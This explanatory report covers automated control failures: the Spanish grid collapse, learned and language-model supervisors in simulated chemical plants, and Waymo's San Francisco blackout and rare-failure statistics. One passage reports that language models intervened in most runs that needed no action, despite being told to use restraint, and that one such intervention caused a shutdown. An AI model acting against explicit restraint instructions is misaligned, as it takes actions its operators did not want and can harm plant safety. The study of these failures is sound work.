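| Plants reduced their output within seconds | Production varies, but only in five-minute steps |
| Voltage rose as plants absorbed less reactive power | The simulator calculates voltages, but agents have no voltage controls |
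| Generators disconnected because of high voltage | The rules provide for automatic disconnection only of overloaded lines |
| The grid oscillated and lost synchronism with France | Left out, because the simulator calculates a steady state at each step |
| Small rooftop solar systems disconnected unobserved | Left out, because agents receive the complete state of the grid |

The whole collapse took less than 90 seconds, so it would fit between two of an agent's decisions. Faster decisions would not be enough, because Zetto and colleagues' agent acts only when a line is heavily loaded, and the leading 2020 agents followed a similar rule. In Spain, lightly loaded lines were part of the problem. An agent that monitors only line loads would do nothing while the voltage rose, and one trained to relieve heavily loaded lines could make the rise worse.

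An alarm might not have helped much either. The first oscillations began at 12:03, and a warning then would have earned most of the available points under the competition's formula. But the operators had already noticed the oscillations, and their measures to reduce them contributed to the high voltage. The operators needed to know that voltage was the greater danger, and the competition's alarms indicate only an area.

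ENTSO-E's panel recommends that generators adjust their reactive power automatically as the voltage changes and that grid operators automate the shunt reactors. These are conventional feedback controls, and ENTSO-E (2026) says the technology for the solutions is ready to deploy. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade in the panel's simulations.

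## Chemical plants and faults that no procedure foresaw

The Spanish grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, but most upsets in a chemical plant take minutes or hours to become dangerous. That leaves time for several layers of protection, including human operators, to act in turn. Engineers write procedures for the faults they expect. When something else happens, operators must work out the cause from alarms and trends and choose a response. At one Japanese plant, a learned controller has taken over some of the operators' routine work. Several researchers now propose that language models take over the harder job of responding to faults that the procedures don't cover.

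### Layers of protection

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant that shows how the layers work together. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the remaining isopropanol. The table tracks the reactor pressure, which is normally 3.0 bar.

| Layer | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating loops | Hold each quantity at its target, or setpoint | Once a minute, a controller adjusts the valve that vents hydrogen |
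| Supervisory control | Choose the setpoints and the production rate | Move the pressure setpoint within 2.5–3.4 bar, or reduce the feed |
| Alarms and operators | Notice what the loops cannot correct, find the cause and intervene | An alarm warns of high pressure before it reaches a protective limit |
| Shutdown system | Prevent an accident | At 4.00 bar, stop the heating and open the vents fully; at 4.35 bar, also cut the feed to 40% and stop the plant |

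The shutdown system works independently of the other layers and overrides them. In the simulation, a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low makes the regulating loop respond to the wrong pressure, but the shutdown system still responds to the true pressure. It also reacts to high pressure whatever the cause, so it doesn't need a diagnosis. It can therefore help with unforeseen faults, as long as they push some monitored quantity past its limit and the equipment still works as commanded. For example, a command to open the vent valve fully has no effect if the valve cannot open beyond 20%.

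Alhazmi (2026) notes in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* that emergency shutdowns stop production and expose equipment to further risks while conditions change. Operators therefore try to recover the plant before it reaches a limit.

Learned controllers can work at different levels of a plant's control system. The one in Japan sets two valves directly, which operators used to do by hand. The language-model systems work in the supervisory layer, where they change setpoints or start spare equipment but cannot move control valves themselves. Neither kind has any control over the shutdown system.

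### Four years on a butadiene column

The Japanese controller runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller. All the performance figures come from these companies.

Operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat as possible instead of steam. Conventional controllers had not managed this, partly because rain and snow changed the temperature suddenly.

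Yokogawa trained a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data (Yokogawa, 2022). In the next stage, operators reviewed each valve setting the policy recommended and, if they accepted it, typed it into the control system. This stage took six months, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

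The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for almost a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the policy used 40% less steam than manual control, according to Yokogawa (2023). ENEOS Materials adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without model-related problems, an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference. Yokogawa's *CENTUM R7.02* release (2026) announced that the company's main plant control system would include AI functions as standard from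 19 November. Other suppliers are also moving towards more autonomy. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), for example, reports a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International.

The four-year run is far longer than any other test of a learned controller described so far, and it included real disturbances such as weather, seasons, daily changes in the feedstock and routine shutdowns. But none of the companies' accounts describes a stuck valve, a false level reading or a loss of steam while the policy was in control, or a deliberate test of such a fault. A fault that occurs once in ten years on average has about a two in three chance of not occurring in four years. The check against past problems is weaker evidence than the run, because recorded data cannot show how the column would have responded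 to the policy's own actions.

The companies' accounts also differ on how well the policy works after changes to the plant. The 2023 release says the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The later customer story says a new, more stable version began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022.

Fixed rules limit the policy's outputs, the plant's alarms and shutdown system remain active, and operators can switch the policy off and return to ordinary control. This fallback is much easier than on a tokamak, because operators used to adjust the valves only every quarter of an hour and so should normally have minutes to take over.

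### Detecting and diagnosing a fault

The butadiene policy keeps a working column steady. Responding to a fault starts with noticing it, and a common statistical method for this is principal component analysis. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz recorded 42 quantities during simulated normal operation: 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight regulating loops. They extracted 23 patterns in which these quantities usually vary together. Every half minute, the monitor calculates two numbers:

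T² = Σ tᵢ² / λᵢ

Q = ‖z − ẑ‖²

Here tᵢ is the present strength of pattern i, and λᵢ is its usual variance. The list z contains the readings on a common scale, and ẑ is the closest match the 23 patterns can produce. T² is high when a familiar pattern is unusually strong, and Q is high when the readings depart from their usual relationships. The water tank with the swapped sensor lines would have a high Q, because the pump voltage would rise without the usual response in the level. Including the controllers' outputs also helps reveal faults that feedback hides, such as a worn pump.

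The monitor confirms a fault when either number exceeds its threshold three times in a row. In four tests, it detected a biased pressure sensor in one minute, a loss of cooling in 1.5 minutes, a failed pump in two minutes and a slowly deteriorating vent valve in 8.5 minutes. The method learns only from normal operation, so it can detect a fault that nobody has listed.

Naming the fault is harder. In 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, a simple program that matched symptoms ranked a true fault first in 14, the language model GPT-5 nano in 15, and GPT-5 mini in 18. All three had a true fault among their top three suggestions every time. But they could choose only from a catalogue that contained the injected faults, so the test does not show how they would handle a fault outside it.

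### From a detected fault to a checked action

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical fault-tolerant control responds reliably to faults that engineers anticipated but has no prepared response to other faults. This gap motivates the use of language models, which can combine equipment diagrams, procedures and descriptions of symptoms, much as an operator does. They can also invent components or ignore a valve's limits, so Vyas and colleagues do not let them act unchecked.

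Suppose deposits build up on the cooling surfaces of a reactor, a fault called fouling. The supervisory system would respond as follows:

1. Monitoring software detects that the cooling valve is opening further than usual while the temperature keeps rising.
2. The system searches a database of the plant's equipment and retrieves what affects the reactor's temperature, which setpoints may change and within what limits.
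3. The language model receives this information and proposes an action. Asking for more cooling is useless if the valve is already fully open, so a good proposal reduces the feed, and the reaction then produces less heat.
4. A separate program, the validator, checks the proposal against rules, in a simulation, or both.
5. If the proposal passes, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the model receives the reason for the rejection and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

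Rules can quickly catch a reference to a non-existent pump or a forbidden setpoint, but they do not predict how the plant will respond. A simulation takes longer, but it can show that the available cooling is not enough to reach a permitted temperature.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested this loop on two simulated plants. GPT-4.1-mini recovered a set of mixing tanks in all 50 runs with a fault, and a chemical reactor in 28 of 30. The older GPT-4o-mini recovered the tanks in 41 runs and the reactor in 23. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs, all on the first attempt. Feedback from the validator can correct a small mistake, but it did not help when the model kept proposing the wrong kind of action. The models also received the identity of the fault from the monitoring software, so the study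 did not test whether they could diagnose it.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers have used the Tennessee Eastman process as a standard test of plant control since 1993. It is a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which purifies the liquid product. The compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, so a problem in one vessel spreads to the others. The reaction releases heat, and the plant is unstable without control.

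The revised version has 50 state variables, 41 noisy measurements and 12 inputs (11 valves and the speed of the reactor's stirrer). Testers can switch on any of 28 programmed disturbances, such as a change in the feed's composition or the loss of a feed. The plant shuts down if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, its temperature reaches 175°C, or any of three vessels holds too much or too little liquid.

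Alhazmi gave reasoning models, which are language models that work through intermediate steps before answering, supervisory authority over this plant. A model could change nine setpoints, switch on two groups of control loops that engineers had designed in advance, run one of four prepared procedures, do nothing, or order a shutdown. One group corrects the feed's composition, and the other cuts production when the plant nears a limit. The validator checked each proposal against fixed bounds. For changes to setpoints or loops, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action.

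Each controller ran 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs of 48 hours each. In 15 runs, the plant would recover by itself. In another 15, the pressure would reach its shutdown limit with only the basic loops running. The other nine required a change of product grade that the basic loops could not follow.

Alhazmi compared the models with three conventional controllers on identical disturbances. Reduced control used only the basic loops, as can happen when composition analysers are out of service. Full control also ran both extra groups of loops from the start. The scripted supervisor followed nine alarm rules and had the same information, actions and validator as the models.

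| Controller | Runs without a shutdown (of 39) | Runs with needless intervention (of 15) | Correct final diagnosis (of 39) | Average output (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
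| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

Without any training for this plant, the models prevented almost every shutdown that occurred under reduced control. Full control and a set of nine simple rules did too, and full control also yielded more production than the models. The models were clearly better than the rules only at finding causes and, by a smaller amount, at keeping up production.

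Even their diagnoses were unstable. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort began with the right cause in only 10 of 39 runs, so an operator who acted on its first suggestion would usually have acted on a wrong one. It ended with the right cause in 26 runs, and in 22 runs it reached the right cause and kept it.

Avoiding a shutdown hardly required diagnosing the disturbance. In a separate test, Alhazmi applied one fixed response to each of a wide range of disturbances. Switching on the loops that cut production when the plant nears a limit kept it running under all five kinds of disturbance he lists. The benchmark is a weak test of reasoning about unfamiliar faults because engineers had already built those loops. The models may well also have learned about the plant's disturbances from papers that have circulated for decades.

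The information the designer gave the model also mattered. At first, the summary of the plant's state listed the target and actual product grades separately. In one scenario, Claude took no action in any of three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two grades to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. For an unforeseen fault, the designer may not know which quantity to include.

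### Interventions that cause a shutdown

Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, even though they had been told to use restraint and had an exact six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. Most of these interventions did no serious harm, but one ended in a shutdown. In that run, GLM-5.2 took five actions in under six hours in response to a feed variation that the basic loops could handle. Together, the actions set off a slow oscillation that drained the stripper.

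In another run, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a change in the feed's composition, but half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a feed loss that had not happened. Its next actions overfilled the stripper. The third shutdown happened when Claude, running at low effort, mistook a composition problem for a sticking valve and corrected the composition too late. At high effort, the same model found the cause and kept the plant running, although a single pair of runs is not enough to show that more reasoning generally helps.

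Every action that led to these shutdowns had passed validation. The validator checked one action at a time over six hours, but the liquid in the stripper built up or drained away over ten hours or more. Claude at high effort had no shutdowns with or without the validator.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) found a similar division of strengths on a simulated distillation column. When the column operated away from its usual conditions, a language model that chose setpoints reached new targets with much less error than a conventional predictive controller. When rejecting a disturbance, however, the model had about ten times the conventional controller's error. Rosenthal recommends leaving ordinary regulation to the conventional controller.

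In the *OperAItor* tests, a wrong action sometimes made the plant shut down sooner. When a drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, one agent lowered the target level, which drained the drum faster. The plant stopped after about 23 simulated minutes, compared with 46 without an agent. Vyas and Mercangöz compared several ways of catching such mistakes. The table shows how many of 20 fault scenarios ended in a shutdown. Without an agent, 18 did.

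| Check before acting | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, new events only | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Checks helped most when the model was very small, or when GPT-5 nano could act every few minutes and so had more chances to do harm. For Llama, the rules may have worked partly as guidance. Once it had to fill in a structured record for each action, it started the spare pump after simple pump failures, where it had previously done nothing. Having a model review its own proposal was unreliable. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

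All of these are small models, and stronger ones might choose better actions. But in a few difficult cases, the larger GPT-5 mini made the same mistake as GPT-5 nano by continuing to increase the flow out of a drum that was already draining.

### Response time

Language models are slow compared with most controllers. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a model controlling two real heaters took an average of 34 seconds per decision, and up to 73. The temperatures kept changing while it revised its proposals, so its information was out of date, which led to more revisions. The model was somewhat less accurate than a conventional PID controller.

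A chemical plant often allows more time. On the Tennessee Eastman process, a change in feed composition took about four hours to cause a shutdown under reduced control, and Alhazmi allowed three minutes for each decision. The *OperAItor* tests included faster faults but paused the simulated plant while the agent worked. One pump failure shut down that plant in 6.9 minutes. GPT-5 nano took two minutes per decision with the simulation check, which would probably have been fast enough. Mistral 7B, running on the researchers' own hardware, averaged 6.75 minutes, which would have left almost no time for the action to work. A simple automatic rule could have started the spare pump at once. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues likewise advises against using language models where rules already cover the problem or the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

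### A validator that knows only modelled faults

A simulation can test a response to a fault only if someone has modelled the fault. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their validator cannot simulate a truly new one. If an unknown leak is draining a vessel, a validator whose simulation omits the leak will predict a steady level and may approve an action that empties the vessel. Rules can be used to check an action without a model of the fault, but an action can follow every procedure and still make the situation worse.

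The main experiments avoided this difficulty. In *OperAItor*, the simulation check used an exact copy of the faulty plant. Alhazmi's simulation, which produced forecasts for both the models and the validator, also started from the plant's exact state and included the active disturbance. The models had to infer the disturbance from a summary of the plant's condition. Alhazmi gave the simulation exact information so that any remaining failures would come from the models' decisions or the checks, not from a poor forecast. His results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a real plant would likely achieve.

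In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, more realistic conditions reduced the share of time the agent ran the plant without handing over to an operator. The share fell from 100% to 84.5% when the simulation had no information about the disturbance. Adding a strict rule against unnecessary intervention, which meant the agent had to be sure before it acted, reduced it to about 40%.

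None of these studies tested a fault that was missing from both the model's list of possible causes and the validator's simulation. Alhazmi's models had to choose a diagnosis from 12 options, and his scenarios included no broken sensors or valves. Language models could plausibly handle faults outside written procedures, since they found causes that simple rules missed, but this remains largely untested. A fair test would include faults kept secret from the people who build the agent, the fault catalogue and the validator.

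Such a test should also give credit for stopping. In four *OperAItor* scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The right response may be to shut the plant down in a controlled way or call for help before the pressure forces an emergency stop.

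## Robotaxis, the San Francisco blackout and the statistics of rare failures

In the chemical-plant tests, the best response to some faults was to call a person. Robotaxis already do this every day. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has remote staff who answer questions from its cars when the driving software is uncertain how to proceed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of the cars to send questions at once, and some blocked traffic while they waited for answers.

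By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, and the company reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. That record is strong evidence about common situations, but it may contain very little information about a citywide emergency.

### Remote assistance as a fallback

Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but do not steer them. A car sends a specific question, an agent replies, and the driving software can accept or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that an exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the agent returns to a general pool. One agent can serve about 43 cars because few of them need help at once.

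Nobody outside the industry knows how often the cars request help from remote operators. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Agents also make mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo that correctly stopped on its own for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An agent in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether the bus had active signals, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

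### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asked an agent to confirm that it could go and waited for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its service, and it had worked well in smaller outages.

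According to the timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back.

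Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and together made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The agency believes the true number was higher, because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

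Firefighters also had to move a Waymo out of the way at the substation. They arrived there at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain every blockage. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had suspended its service by then, but refusing new passengers did not clear the cars that had already stopped.

Waymo has a telephone hotline for emergency services that need a car moved. On the evening of the blackout, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was a second fallback for when the first left a car in the road, and the same power cut overloaded both.

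### A small queue calculation

This example uses invented numbers, but its ratio of agents to cars is close to Waymo's. Ten agents serve 400 cars and each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 20 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends questions at random times, once every 40 minutes on average. That makes ten questions a minute and keeps the agents busy half the time. Standard queueing theory predicts about 4% of the questions have to wait, for six seconds on average.

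Now every traffic light in the city goes dark. Each car reaches a dark signal after five minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. If nobody had to wait, the cars would send 80 questions a minute, four times what the agents can answer. A waiting car sends no new questions, so the queue stops growing when

400 / (5 + W) = 20

Here W is the wait in minutes, and the solution is W = 15. Each car drives for five minutes and then waits for 15, so at any moment about 300 of the 400 cars are stopped at junctions. One such six-hour outage a year takes up less than 0.1% of the year and hardly changes the agents' average workload.

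Waymo could fix this by keeping more than 40 agents on duty, most of whom would usually have nothing to do, or by having the cars request help less often. If they requested help at only one dark signal in ten, the outage would add eight requests a minute to the usual ten, and the original ten agents would be just enough. Waymo mainly chose the second approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets the cars cross dark signals with fewer requests, and an automatic alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase.

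Waymo's published averages do not fully explain the backlog. Spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, 7,000 crossings come to about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a full minute of an agent's time, 20 agents could have handled them. The requests must therefore have come in a much sharper peak, taken much longer, or reached only some of the agents. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, in which case answering the car at the back of a line does not help until the car at the front moves.

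At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

### Whether a stopped car is in a safe state

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, argued that the blackout was not an edge case, since California loses power so often.

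Several experts first suspected that the mobile network had failed, but Waymo has since attributed the delays to the number of requests. A larger power cut could still disable the network, and then the cars would get no answers at all.

Smith objects to how the industry defines a safe stop. The industry's standard for driving automation uses "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue, and Smith has argued for years that the term needs a minimum requirement. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not has arguably failed to reach that state. Whether it is safe for one car to stop depends on how many others stop for the same reason, because one stopped car is usually a nuisance, but a few dozen can close a road to ambulances.

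Another group failure occurred on 4 July 2026, this time without a power cut, when more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Several ran out of charge in the gridlock, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). The common cause was a crowd, so the new blackout alerts could not have helped.

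San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse those plans with the city. Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules should address.

### What a driving record can prove

Suppose a car has the same unknown probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

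e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

Any higher failure rate would make the clean record less likely. The same formula works for hours or miles. For example, ANYmal competed for four hours without a failure, which rules out only failure rates above one every 80 minutes.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet without a single death needs

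n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A record with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below some limit. Estimating the rate itself to within 20% takes about 96 events, because the relative error of a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers. The times in brackets assume four million miles a week, the pace Waymo reported in February 2026.

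| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a lower rate | Miles to estimate a rate equal to the human one within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (16 months) | 8.8 billion (42 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (1 week) | 125 million (7 months) |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (3 days) | 51 million (3 months) |

A large fleet can measure its injury rate within a reasonable time, but its death rate remains uncertain for much longer because deaths are rarer. Safer cars need more miles for the same precision, since cars that injure people a tenth as often have to drive ten times as far to record the same number of injuries.

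### Correlated events and software updates

The formula assumes independent trials. When 829 cars drive through the same blackout, they all depend on the same software and the same remote staff, so their results are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated trials to 1 for identical ones. If all 829 cars form one group (n = m = 829), they provide as much information as about ten independent trials when r is 0.1, and as much as a single trial when r is 1.

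For citywide emergencies, the sample size is the number of emergencies. If a company's fleet got through five large blackouts without a mass stall, the company still could not rule out a 45% chance of one in the next blackout. Small outages don't count as trials of large ones, because a queue of requests to staff shows almost no delay until demand approaches capacity. A larger fleet reaches that point sooner unless the company hires more staff or reduces the number of requests per car.

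The formula also assumes that p is constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to *Investigation*, a document from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The next month, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then began to drive on after stopping for school buses.

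Waymo explains the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature keeps the cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The fault required both the older feature and the new predictions, so the earlier 100 million miles, driven without the new predictions, could not have revealed it.

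If a tester counted only miles driven since the latest release, six weeks at Waymo's February pace would give 24 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. Counting only those miles is too strict, since most of the software carries over between releases, but no formula gives the proportion of the old miles that should still count.

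### Simulating rare failures

Because road miles accumulate slowly, engineers also test in simulators, where they can make dangerous situations more common. One method is importance sampling. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 1% of these cases. It then crashes once in a million encounters. A reasonably precise estimate needs about 100 crashes, and so 100 million ordinary simulated encounters. If the engineers put a dangerous cut-in into every run, 10,000 runs are enough, and each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. In general, the estimate is

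p̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and I is 1 if run xᵢ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the run's probability in real traffic, p, divided by its probability in the simulation, q. The method is accurate only if every kind of failure has some chance of occurring under q. In this example, the runs would miss any crash that happens without a cut-in.

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The method searches for the most probable route to a failure. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances in a simulation and receives more reward for likely ones, provided they end in a failure. The adversary that toppled ANYmal was not rewarded for choosing likely disturbances within its limits. Stress testing gives engineers specific failures to fix, but it does not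 estimate how often failures occur.

Traffic is difficult for both methods. A scene may contain dozens of vehicles that can each act differently at every moment, and almost none of the combinations lead to a crash. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this the "curse of rarity". A learning algorithm trained on ordinary traffic gets useful information from only a tiny part of its data, so it needs more data for rarer events. Importance sampling can become unreliable when the simulator changes the behaviour of many vehicles at many moments, because each run's final weight is then a product of many fractions, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the estimate.

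Feng, Liu and colleagues offered a solution in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the safety-critical ones together. The simulated vehicles around the tested car learned from this data when to make a dangerous move. Otherwise they followed a model of normal human driving, which kept the weights manageable. The team also drove a real car on test tracks while feeding its software simulated traffic along with the real surroundings. They found that the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

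This largely solves the mileage problem for crashes between vehicles that the simulator models well. Like the validators in the chemical-plant studies, it does not help with events the simulator leaves out. A model of road traffic alone, for example, does not include remote staff or a telephone hotline. Counting crashes would not have exposed the blackout problem either, because a car stopped in a queue may never hit anything.

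Power cuts are common in California, so Waymo could have foreseen this kind of event and prepared for it. A model as simple as the queue calculation would have shown that a large power cut could overwhelm the agents. Koopman recommends mock disaster drills at the company's test sites, with city officials taking part. These drills would include the staff, telephones and parking arrangements that driving simulators usually omit.

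### Crash rates and closed freeway lanes

In the February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. Entrepreneur's *Waymo has nearly 4000 cars on the road* gives a later figure of 94%, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 95% as of September 2026. All three figures are Waymo's own. A reduction this large over so many miles is substantial evidence that the cars are in fewer crashes with serious injuries in the kind of driving they mostly do.

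The cars also repeated one mistake in April and May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on 11 and 19 April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Either the software had not recognised the construction zone, or it had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and recalled 3,871 cars. It began resuming freeway rides on 25 June.

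Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymos had eight more incidents with closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars entered a construction zone. Soon afterwards, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

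At the end of November, Rivers reported two new recalls, each of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. The remedy so far for the first problem is to keep the cars off freeways. This fallback is sensible because it works even though nobody yet knows how to make the cars recognise every closure.

Waymo knows of no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November. But the pattern of five cars in one day in Phoenix, seven near San Francisco and three in November again shows that errors in a fleet can be correlated. If one human driver in 1,000 misreads a row of cones, most of the others still stay out, but cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so several can enter a construction zone before anyone stops them.

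### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo installed its school-bus fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to review whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the regulator said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The public version of the filing does not give the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

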